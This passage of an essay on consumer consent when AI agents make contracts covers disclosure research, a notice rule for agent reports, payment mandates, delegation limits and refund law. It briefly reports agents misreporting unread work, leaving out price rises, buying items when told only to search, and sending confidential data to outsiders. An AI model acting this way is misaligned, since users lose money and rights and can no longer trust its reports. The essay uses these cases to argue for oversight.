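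In 2009 the American Law Institute approved principles for software contracts that encouraged sellers to make buyers click "I agree" beside the text. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, used browsing records from 47,399 households and 81 software retailers to test whether shoppers ignored licences because the links were hard to find. Some retailers only linked to the licence somewhere on the site. Others made buyers click to accept it, with the text one further click away. At the retailers that required a click, visitors began to pay 381 times and opened the licence in two of those cases.

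Compulsory acceptance produced one extra reader for every 278 shoppers, averaged over six ways of counting. Marotta-Wurgler found no clear gain after allowing for differences between products, companies and shoppers. Three retailers went further and displayed the whole licence in a box on the payment page. Visitors spent a median of 65 seconds on that page, and in that time they also had to type in their personal details.

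Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and planted outrageous terms in its terms of service to see who would notice. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the law professor Jeff Sovern in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. The terms said that users would "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network, and that it could share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

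About three-quarters of the students took a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses. Since so few students noticed the clauses, most of those who declined must have had other reasons.

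Students joining a social network may have less at stake than someone taking on a year of broadband payments. No court would enforce the clause about children, so a student who saw it might not have taken it seriously, but this can't explain why students agreed without seeing it.

### Understanding and acting

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, tested 18 ways of presenting terms and privacy policies. Telling customers how long a privacy policy takes to read raised the rate of opening it by 105%. But the team also reports that fewer than 1% of people click through to the full text of online contracts, and doubling a rate that low would still leave about 98% of customers who don't open the text.

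Understanding is easier to improve. Simple changes in presentation raised it by as much as 36% in the team's tests. In a 2022 experiment, Wulf found that efforts to improve a disclosure helped people read, retain and understand more of it when they had a real incentive to learn their rights and obligations. The incentive matters because most people who order broadband don't expect to need the exit clause. Short wording doesn't guarantee understanding either. Many people who read the six-word sentence "Disputes are subject to binding arbitration" won't realize that they are losing access to a court.

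A customer who understands a term may still be unable to act on it. In Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, shoppers who opened the licence were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided the licence was. This evidence is limited, because shoppers opened the licence in only a few dozen of the recorded visits, and most of them skimmed it. But a plausible explanation is that they had no better alternative. If every broadband provider uses the same arbitration clause, for example, a customer who learns of it can only accept it or go without broadband. By contrast, a customer who knew about the marketing permission could have unticked the box and kept the plan.

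Websites can also make a real choice laborious. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, propose a way to measure this for cookie banners and similar screens. Their index adds up four burdens that a visitor meets before finding a usable alternative to "Accept all":

PSI = α(D/vh) + βT + γF + δH

D/vh is the distance scrolled, measured in screen heights, and T is the time taken. F is the number of times keyboard navigation loops, and H is the number of hidden controls the visitor has to open. The auditor chooses the weights α, β, γ and δ. The index measures the page, not what anyone understood, but its premise applies equally to agents. If an agent mentions the marketing permission but leaves the user to search the provider's account settings, the user will probably never act on the information, though the agent could do the search itself.

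### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that the method itself is flawed. Mandated disclosure rules require one party to give another a standard set of information before a decision. They found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. For such a rule to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, businesses must present it properly, and customers must read, understand and use it. These steps rarely all succeed. They add that disclosure rules can hurt the people they are supposed to help, partly by driving out better regulation.

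*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), an account of the two scholars' later book, calls mandated disclosure "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". It distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one document, from accumulation, which is too many documents. Accumulation persists even if every document is excellent. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler mortgage form that scored well in laboratory tests, but it is one of at least 50 forms a borrower receives when completing a mortgage. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who requires a new form uses up a little of it, without considering that this leaves less attention for the other forms.

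The number of reports is the more serious problem for agents. If an agent makes 20 commitments a week and reports each one clearly, its user may soon skip or skim the reports, as students did with NameDrop's terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that information overload predicted less reading, both when people signed up and when a service changed its terms.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information sometimes helps people decide, and limit their criticism to the standard package that a lawmaker prepares in advance for everybody. Better evidence supports a different kind of message, one about a person's own affairs that arrives when that person can act on it.

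### A warning that worked

British bank customers who try to spend more than they have in their account may owe an overdraft charge, or a fee if the bank rejects the payment. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) tested text-message alerts on more than a million customers of two large banks. In the trial with the strongest result, the bank texted customers at the start of a one-day grace period, and they could avoid the charge by moving enough money into the account before a cut-off time. The trial compared customers whose alerts began in November 2017 with those whose alerts began the following February, when regulation made them compulsory. The alerts reduced these charges by 13% to 18%. That was only £0.39 to £0.46 per customer per month, but the average includes customers who would have paid nothing anyway.

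Other messages on the same subject were much less effective. Texts warning of a low balance had no clear effect, although Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Sending out an SMS*, do not rule out a worthwhile one. An earlier evaluation found that annual summaries of account use had no effect on charges. Adams and colleagues report that only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for any alert by early 2015, which is why the banks in the trials enrolled people automatically. An agent that reports contract terms only to users who find the right setting would probably reach few users.

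Sovern observes in *Study finds a disclosure that helps* that a text warning of a problem differs from a stack of disclosures at the start of a transaction. The text gave customers one piece of information while they could still act on it, and the action was obvious. Customers in a follow-up survey did not find the alerts annoying, but they received only occasional messages about a single account.

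The alerts were only partly successful. According to Grubb and colleagues, customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using savings or cheaper credit they already had, but the alerts achieved less than half of the possible saving. Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning* quotes the researchers as saying "additional measures are necessary to fully protect consumers". The trials refute the strongest version of Ben-Shahar's claim, that disclosure does not work and cannot be fixed. But they also show that most of the charges remained despite short, accurate and well-timed messages, so an agent's provider cannot assume that a user knows about an exit fee just because the agent sent a message about it.

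### How an agent's report differs from fine print

A broadband provider writes one contract for all its customers and tries to cover every dispute it can foresee, whereas an agent writes to one person who has just asked for broadband and wants to know how the search went. The agent can leave out the router warranty and work out what the exit fee would mean for this user. Its report also arrives in a conversation the user started, so the user doesn't have to find a link.

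Ben-Shahar thinks "information intermediaries", who digest complicated material and give advice, largely replace mandated disclosure where they exist and are reliable. An agent that reads contracts could be such an intermediary for people who would never pay a lawyer to check a $40 broadband plan.

The difficulty is that an agent's reports may be unreliable. A summary can hide a term more completely than fine print does, because a customer who has only the summary sees no sign that anything is missing and has no contract to search for the word "fee". A fluent summary also gives people less reason to open the original. In the file-review experiment described earlier, most agents that had left files unread did not honestly say so, and Geoffrey Fowler's agent mentioned a coming price rise only when Fowler asked about the full price. The overdraft texts avoided this problem because a customer's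 balance triggered them, whereas a language model has to select what to mention.

Someone checking an agent's account of a contract has to compare it with the contract, to catch terms the agent misread, and with a list of what the user needed to know, to catch terms the agent read correctly but left out. For example, "Your broadband is set up at $40 a month" can match the contract and still omit terms the user needed to know.

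The agent's report may also serve the interests of the company behind it. A company that earns a commission from the broadband provider has a reason not to mention a fee that might send the user elsewhere. Even without a commission, a message full of drawbacks makes the company's product look less impressive than "all done". The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to make sure their agents don't mislead customers, including by omission. For example, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. These disclosures would help a user judge whether $40 was a good price, but they would not reveal the exit fee, which needs a rule about the commitment itself.

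### A notice rule

Notice means telling the principal about a commitment, whether before or after the agent makes it. A useful rule must keep reports short, or accumulation will defeat it, and it must make omissions easy to spot. Marotta-Wurgler suggests a brief standard label for contracts, like the nutrition label on food. An agent could fill in such a label for any contract without waiting for sellers to adopt it. For most consumer commitments, six facts would be enough:

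- **Price:** the full amount, including fees and any later increase.
- **Duration:** how long the commitment binds the user.
- **Renewal:** whether it continues automatically, at what price, and how to stop it.
- **Exit cost:** what the user would pay or lose by leaving early.
- **Rights given up:** for example, the right to take a dispute to court.
- **Data shared:** what the other party may do with the user's information beyond fulfilling the order.

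Each item covers something that people often don't expect. JustAnswer's customers paid a few dollars for one answer and were unknowingly enrolled in a monthly subscription, which the renewal line would have revealed. The Behavioural Insights Team gives unexpected early termination fees as its example of what people regret when they haven't understood a contract.

The agent should report on all six facts every time, writing "none" where there is nothing to report and "not found" where it could not tell. Otherwise, when a report doesn't mention an exit fee, the user cannot know whether the contract has none or the agent forgot to look. For a simple purchase, most of the answers are "none", and one sentence can cover them. The agent should put the facts in the message that tells the user the task is finished. In an activity log they would go unread, as software licences do when they are one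 click away.

The same list applies to commitments that aren't purchases. An agent that cancels a subscription should mention that the user loses an old price the company no longer offers. One that accepts a flat for the user should report the rent and the length of the lease.

Any fixed list will miss something. A monthly data limit could matter more to someone who works from home than the exit fee, and a provider could respond to the list by moving its harshest terms into a category the list doesn't cover. The six facts are therefore a minimum, and the agent must also report any other material fact. It should begin with the fact most likely to change this user's mind. If the company that runs the agent earns money from the deal, the report should include that too.

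### The broadband report, rewritten

Here is the broadband agent's message again, rewritten to follow the rule:

> I've ordered your broadband at $40 a month for 12 months. Leaving early costs $150. I found no terms on renewal. Disputes with the provider go to private arbitration, not to court. I left a box ticked that lets the provider use your data for marketing. The plan doesn't depend on this permission, and I can withdraw it if you reply "stop".

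This message is 62 words long instead of nine. At 250 words a minute, a slow estimate of adult reading speed, the user needs about 15 seconds to read it. In it, the agent explains the effect of arbitration and lets the user change the only easily changed term with a one-word reply. The agent also says that it doesn't know what happens after 12 months, which the user may want to find out before the year ends.

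If the agent can see a house move in the user's calendar, it should put the exit fee first and calculate the total cost: "If you cancel when you move in three months, you will have paid $270 for three months of broadband." Reporting only the standard facts in the standard order would meet the rule's minimum but make the exit fee, the most important fact for this user, easy to miss.

The sentence about the marketing box shows that a bad decision is still bad when the agent reports it. If telling the user were enough to excuse it, an agent could accept every optional extra on a page and leave the user to reverse each one with a separate reply.

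### What a late report can and cannot do

The rewritten message still arrives after the order. The overdraft text also came late, when the account was already short of money, but it was useful because the bank had given customers a day to put things right. The value of the broadband report likewise depends on what the user can still change. They can withdraw the marketing permission for the future, but they can cancel the contract cheaply only if the provider or the law allows it. Otherwise, they learn of a $150 charge that they can no longer refuse, though they can at least take it into account when deciding when to move.

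A late report also affects how to interpret what the user does next. Three monthly payments were poor evidence of ratification after the original one-line message, but after the longer one they would look much more like informed approval. The user can now object promptly, but loses some of the protection that came from not knowing. This is fair if the user read the message, but if they didn't, it strengthens the provider's argument without informing the user.

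Like any later approval, a user's reply to such a report cannot give consent retroactively. Suppose the provider passes the user's details to its marketing department within an hour of the order, and the user reads the agent's message that evening and replies that they don't mind. The reply permits the provider to keep using the details, but the provider still used them that afternoon without the user's agreement.

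Repeated reports can, however, affect what an agent may do next. If a user reads every month that the agent has renewed the same subscription and never objects, the agent has some reason to believe that another renewal is welcome. This inference depends on the user reading the reports, and the experiments with software licences give little reason to think users do. An explicit instruction to keep renewing would be much better evidence of permission.

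## Permission given in advance: spending limits, mandates and standing rules

A user can't refuse an order they learn about only after the agent has placed it, but they can give permission beforehand. A mandate is a recorded permission that states in advance what an agent may commit to and within what limits. For example, a user might permit an agent to renew any subscription under $10 a month. That permission covers each renewal because the user understands which decisions they have left to the agent.

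A user who tells an agent to "handle my subscriptions" has also given permission, but knows very little about what the agent will do. It might renew, cancel or upgrade, at any price and for any length of time. Naming the type of action rules out some of these outcomes. A price cap limits the cost of each purchase, but the user also needs a total budget, since 20 subscriptions at $9 a month come to $180 a month. A list of permitted sellers keeps the agent away from companies the user has never heard of. An expiry date stops the agent from relying on a permission the user has forgotten.

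The user should also be able to withdraw the permission easily. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to let software operate an account, and the definition requires the permission to be revocable and limited in scope. Withdrawal doesn't undo earlier commitments, so a user who cancels the mandate after the agent has signed a 12-month contract still has the contract.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) compares delegation to a contract whose conditions software checks whenever the agent acts. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets, or its authority might expire in 10 seconds. If it passes part of the task to another agent, the second agent's permission must be narrower than the first agent's.

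### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment to test, so AP2 is still better evidence of how mandates could work than of how people shop.

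AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold sneakers. The user permits one pair, from one shop, for at most $200, within the next hour. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits but do not yet refer to a particular order. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable items and sellers. The payment mandate sets the maximum price and who may receive the money.
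2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software adds a digital signature that exposes any later change.
3. The user leaves. The agent assembles an order, and the shop signs it.
4. The agent writes "closed" versions of both mandates for this exact order, priced at $199, and signs them with its own digital key.
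5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandates against the limits and releases a payment token for this order. The card network may check them too.
6. The shop checks that the order matches the checkout mandates and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

A user who is present sees the finished order and approves it directly, so the open mandates are unnecessary. If a shop can't tell whether an order meets an absent user's limits, it can call the user back to approve the order.

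To protect the user's privacy, the agent shows each company only the limits that company needs to check. The shop sees the items the user allowed, while the payment companies see the amount, the recipient and the payment method. Both sides' records contain a code calculated from the order, which lets an investigator match them later. AP2 is also designed to keep the user's conversation with the agent private, so if the user told the agent something that isn't in the mandate, neither the shop nor the card network would know.

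In one of AP2's two arrangements, the agent's provider signs the mandate on the user's behalf, and the other companies trust the provider to have shown it to the user and obtained consent.

AP2's built-in limits cover sellers, items, payment methods, total spending, and the size, frequency and dates of payments. None of them covers contract length, exit fees, arbitration or marketing permissions. In the sneaker example, the shop's signed order mentions 30-day returns, but no built-in limit lets the user require them.

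A broadband user could limit the agent to 12 monthly payments of up to $40 each, with a total budget of $480. These limits would control the agent's payments but not the user's debts. The provider could still claim $150 from a user who left after three months, even if the payment mandate did not allow the charge.

### Who pays for an unapproved purchase

Mandates can settle some disputes. In an explanation of an earlier version of AP2, Google Cloud considers a user who wanted teal shoes but approved blue ones shown on the screen. The user signed for the blue shoes, so they are responsible. A user who is absent at the time of purchase signs only for limits, and a purchase can meet those limits and still not be what the user wanted.

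Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a different failure. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway, much as Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. The retailer has a record of the order, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The agent may have used an account permission that the user granted weeks earlier and that still allowed checkout.

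In Luitel's example, a shop that required a valid AP2 mandate should have refused the order, because the user had not signed one for a shirt. The example is therefore more troubling for shops that accept older forms of account access. But when a purchase is within signed limits, good records may help the seller more than the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* offers mandates and receipts as evidence in disputes but does not cover how those disputes are resolved.

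Other rules do not yet settle who pays either. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay treats a purchase based on a misunderstood instruction as a dispute rather than fraud. Worldpay notes that Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic transfers, assumes that a customer either authorised a payment or did not. Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

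A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's request to the final outcome across every company involved. Even that evidence would not determine who bears the loss. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from a workshop of 30 experts that audit trails are not enough for human oversight unless they connect to actual responsibilities.

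### The delegation envelope

AP2 checks whether an order meets fixed limits, but an agent also has to decide what to do when it is unsure what its permission covers. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that someone has authorised in advance. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks when an action is at the boundary. If an action is outside the envelope, the agent must stop or refer the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

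In simplified symbols, the agent may take an action *a* without asking only if

p(a) ≥ t(s(a))

p(a) is the probability that the permission covers the action, and s(a) is the action's severity. The threshold t is the certainty required, and it never falls as severity rises. The permission covers an action only if the agent understood the task, relied on acceptable information, used a permitted method and had the authority to act.

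Suppose an agent must be 80% sure it has permission before holding a broadband offer free of charge, and 99% sure before signing a year-long contract. If it is 90% sure its permission covers both, it may hold the offer but must ask before signing. The probability concerns only what the user permitted, so a bargain does not expand the agent's permission.

Armesto and Kolb describe an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but it needs approval to change an international trip. They also point out that a series of steps can be forbidden even if each step is allowed. With a $40 cap on each purchase, for instance, an agent could order a $40 broadband plan and then rent a $12 router separately, so the advance permission must also limit the total.

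The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb did not test it on users. It also depends on the agent's estimate of what it is permitted to do, which may be wrong. An agent that is overconfident about what "about $40" covers would rarely ask.

### An envelope for the broadband contract

A user who knew something about broadband contracts might write this mandate:

> Order home broadband for up to $40 a month, including fees. You may accept a minimum term of up to 12 months and an exit fee of up to $50. Refuse optional data sharing. Ask me before accepting anything else that costs money or takes away a right. This permission ends on Friday.

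The agent could then handle the original order page as follows:

| Term | Limit in the mandate | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| $40 a month | Up to $40 | Accept |
| 12-month term | Up to 12 months | Accept |
| $150 exit fee | Up to $50 | Reject this plan and look for another |
| Arbitration clause | No specific permission | Ask the user |
| Ticked marketing box | Refuse optional sharing | Untick the box |

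The original phrase "about $40" would have set a less precise limit than this mandate's fixed cap. The agent should ask about a $43 plan, which might fall within that limit, but a $75 plan would clearly exceed it.

An agent may need to ask the user even when a commitment is within the written limits. If the user's calendar shows a house move, the mandate still allows a 12-month term, but the agent should ask first because the move makes the permission less certain and a mistake more expensive.

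### Whether people use bounded permissions

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called Conleash, which checks an agent's actions before they reach tools such as email or a file system. An ordinary permission prompt lets the user allow a tool once or always, and "always" covers every later use of that tool. Conleash offers limited permissions, such as permission to search one folder, and asks again only when the agent tries to exceed them.

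Sixteen people took part, in individual sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with Conleash and three with ordinary prompts, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of tasks with prompts. All six tasks used recordings of an agent's actions. In two, the agent did only what the user had asked, such as scheduling meetings. In the other four, it also did things the user hadn't asked for. For example, an agent asked to email a project update to a team at one company also sent confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

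Participants chose a bounded "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash. With ordinary prompts, they chose an unlimited "Always Allow" in 13.3%, even though many had said they used blanket permissions to get rid of prompts. Conleash allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

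In three further tasks, participants wrote rules in their own words and then worked with a live agent. In one task, the agent was to find a birthday gift for a friend who likes hiking, but not check out without the participant's permission. Conleash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three were too vague for it, such as "don't touch my photos".

The results suggest that people will set boundaries if software offers convenient ones. But the sample was small, and one of the researchers moderated every session, which may have encouraged favourable answers. None of the tasks involved a contract with terms like an exit fee. Conleash also cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", so it lacks one of the features that make a mandate informative. More importantly, the researchers told participants what the rules had to protect, so the study does not show whether people would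 have thought of the right restrictions by themselves.

### What limits leave out

The main objection to permission given in advance is that limits cover only what the user thought to specify, and unpleasant surprises usually come from something else. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a $400 limit on a flight, which stops a $450 purchase but allows a $380 flight to the wrong airport, or a cheap fare that excludes carry-on luggage. A $10 cap would not have stopped an agent from signing up for JustAnswer's subscription, because the first payment was only a few dollars.

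Ibrahim and Li identify a more general cause, which is that agents can take new actions that nobody listed when granting permission. A user can't list every possible contract term either. Someone who has never heard of exit fees won't set a limit on them, so mandates protect experienced customers better than the people who most need protection.

An agent could help by asking about the six facts from the notice rule when the user creates a mandate. The user would then have to set a maximum exit fee, even if they hadn't known such fees existed. But they might still not think of other charges, such as $200 for failing to return a router within 14 days of cancellation.

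### Forbidding unspecified burdens by default

A better reply to the objection is to reverse the default, so that the agent may accept a duty, a cost or the loss of a right only if the mandate permits it. The user no longer has to foresee the router charge, because the agent cannot accept it without permission. The agent must notice such terms instead, and although it can read the whole contract, it may still miss or misunderstand something.

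This default does not need the user's consent in the way a default permission would. If the agent refuses a contract, the user owes nothing and loses no rights, although they may miss a good deal. If a company wrote a default that let its agent accept "customary fees", the user would need to know about and understand that rule before it could count as their consent.

AP2 already works this way for items. If a user permits one pair of sneakers and the agent's order also includes socks, the order fails. An order for the right sneakers with an unexpected exit fee could pass, because the built-in limits do not cover such terms. AP2 also requires companies to treat any limit they do not recognise as failed, but this helps only if someone wrote the limit into the mandate. Developers can define new types of limit, including one for exit fees. Until a seller's software could check that limit, orders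 placed with the seller would fail or require the user to return.

The default makes agents abandon more tasks. Suppose that, for each of the six facts, the user's mandate covers what the agent finds in 90% of contracts. If the six are independent, the mandate covers all of them in only 53% of contracts (0.9⁶), so the agent must turn down the other 47%. At 98% for each fact, it would turn down 11%.

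Trying other sellers helps if their terms differ. An agent with a 47% chance of rejecting each plan would reject all five of five independent plans only about 2% of the time. But if every provider requires arbitration and the mandate doesn't permit it, the agent will reject every plan. In that case, only the user can decide whether having broadband is worth giving up access to a court.

The user's answer can become a new rule, as it does with Conleash, so that the agent doesn't ask the same question on the next broadband order. The rule should stay narrow, because someone who accepts arbitration for a $40 internet plan has not accepted it for a dispute with a hospital.

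Some tasks cannot wait for the user to reply. AP2's documentation gives the example of an agent that buys two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If the agent stops to ask about the tickets being non-refundable, they may sell out before the user replies. A user who cares more about seeing the concert than about getting a refund can permit non-refundable tickets in the mandate. The agent can ask about this when the user sets the task, since the user may be away when the tickets go on sale.

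## Undoing a commitment after the fact

A user whose agent has bought non-refundable concert tickets can only go to the concert or lose the money. Many other commitments can be undone. If the user can cancel within two weeks for a full refund, it may seem to matter less that the agent didn't ask them first.

A right to undo a commitment protects the user's choice only under four conditions. The user has to learn of the commitment, and of the right to undo it, while that right lasts. They need enough time to think and act. Undoing the commitment has to take little money or effort, or the burden becomes a reason to keep it. The other party must also be able to return to roughly its original position, since otherwise undoing the commitment leaves someone who relied on it worse off.

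An unreported commitment fails the first condition and usually makes the second useless too, because most cancellation periods run whether or not the user knows about the contract. The broadband user heard only that the service cost $40 a month. If they had two weeks to cancel, that period ended about 11 weeks before they moved out and discovered the exit fee.

### Fourteen days in Europe

Under the European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive* (CRD, 2011), someone who buys from a business online has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The seller must then refund every payment, including the cost of standard delivery. The consumer normally pays to return the goods, and for any value the goods lose because the consumer did more than inspect them.

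The 14-day withdrawal period begins when the consumer receives the goods or, for services, on the day of the contract. A user who receives an unexpected parcel learns of the purchase as the period starts. When an agent signs the user up for a service, there may be no parcel, and the whole period can pass unnoticed. The seller must confirm the contract in a lasting form such as an email, but an agent that manages the user's inbox might file the email as routine.

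Suppose the broadband order were made in the EU, with the same prices in euros. A user who learned of the exit fee on day 10 could withdraw and be free of the 12-month term, the fee and the arbitration clause. If they had expressly asked for the service to start immediately, they would owe a share of the year's €480 for those 10 days, or about €13. Otherwise they would owe nothing. But withdrawal ends the whole contract, so the user could not keep the €40 plan and drop only the exit fee.

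If the seller fails to tell the consumer about the right of withdrawal, the withdrawal period runs for another 12 months. A user who moved out after three months could still withdraw, recover the €120 they had paid and owe no exit fee. A provider that had described the right on its order page would argue that it had told the consumer, even though only the agent read the page. The European Union rules make the seller prove that it gave the information, but they do not address whether informing a consumer's software is enough.

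Many purchases carry no right of withdrawal. ECC-Net, a network of European consumer advice centres, lists as examples plane, train and concert tickets, hotel bookings and car rentals for specific dates, personalised goods, and downloads the consumer has started after agreeing to lose the right. The directive also excludes goods that spoil quickly, and it does not apply to renting a home. These exceptions cover much of what people might ask an agent to book.

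Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell online have also had to provide a withdrawal function. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, the label must read "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and the function must stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm. The seller then acknowledges the withdrawal, giving its date and time. ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) explains that the website or app that took the order must also make withdrawal easy. An agent could probably complete these steps in seconds. But a user who ordered through a chatbot may never have seen the seller's website, and a button there does not alert them to a contract they don't know about.

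### Three days in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is much narrower. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales made away from a shop, including door-to-door sales over $25 and sales at trade shows, according to FindLaw. Other laws give a similar right for many loans secured on the borrower's home and, in some states, for gym memberships or dance lessons. The FTC rule does not cover an ordinary online order for broadband.

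*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces these rules to worries about high-pressure selling in the 1960s. Customers at home couldn't walk away from a salesperson as they could in a shop, and some bought things just to get the salesperson to leave. Three days gave the pressure time to wear off. Nobody pressured the broadband user, and time to reflect doesn't help them because they don't know about the commitment.

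### How often people cancel

Even people who know what they have bought rarely use these rights. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses that they thought were subject to cooling-off rules, mostly home improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of them said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

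Buyers cancelled more often when sellers told them about the right to cancel aloud as well as in writing. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also spoke about it. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The figures are sellers' own estimates, and only one in nine businesses agreed to take part. Sellers who mention the right may also differ from the others in ways that affect cancellations.

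Sovern also describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC. Many had bought something from a door-to-door seller or at a sales party in the previous year, but none reported using the three-day right to cancel. Most were satisfied with their purchases, and 80% of the buyers said they had heard about the right before agreeing. But 82% did not receive the item until after the three days had passed, so they could not try it before the right expired.

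Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports a similar result from an Australian study. Customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller asked them whether they still wanted to opt in.

Cooling-off rights may be useful even if few people use them. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern suggested that businesses might respond to cooling-off periods by offering better deals, which fewer customers would want to cancel. But this works only if sellers expect customers to notice a bad deal in time to cancel. Sellers have less reason to expect that when an agent signs the contract and tells its user only the price.

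An agent could follow the example of the sellers who mentioned the right aloud. The broadband report could end, "You can cancel without paying the exit fee until 14 March. Reply 'cancel' and I'll do it." The user then wouldn't have to find the correct form or face an awkward conversation. Some dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey had done nothing because they feared offending the salesperson. The user would still have to read the message and recognise that the contract is bad for them.

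### Disputing the payment

Once the cancellation period has passed, a user might ask their bank to reverse the payment. In the US, their rights depend partly on whether the payment was "unauthorized", which has a narrower meaning in banking rules than in ordinary speech.

For debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation E, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If a relative with permission to use the card spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable".

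Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes software. This probably doesn't help a user who wants to undo a transfer their agent made. If the agent is a tool, the user initiated the transfer. If the company behind the agent initiated it, the user had given that company access. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) also concludes that the law presumes the consumer authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond what they intended.

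Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. Under federal law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1643*). But *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Geoffrey Fowler's agent bought eggs when it had permission only to search for them. However, the store received the order from Fowler's own account, which might be enough for apparent authority, and he would have received a benefit if he kept the eggs.

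Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase. A user might refuse a parcel on this ground, but can hardly refuse three months of broadband they have already used. A successful dispute returns the payment but does not by itself cancel the contract, so the provider could still demand the exit fee by other means.

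American Express plans to go further. In *The next generation of commerce* (2026), it promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, provided the agent is registered and has sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. In November 2026, Kiplinger described American Express as the only credit card provider offering such protection. The protection would suit the egg case better than the broadband contract. If the record read "home broadband for about $40 a month", the order would match it, so the exit fee might not count as an error.

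All of these protections depend on the user noticing the payment. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the consumer's liability depends partly on when they notify the bank, even for a payment that the law clearly treats as unauthorised, such as one made by a thief.

### An error rule written for the other party's software

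Some commentators find a broader right in section 10(2) of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions. Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read the section as letting the customer reverse such a purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and they point out that no contract can remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section similarly and adds that the right applies "even if the user made the error".

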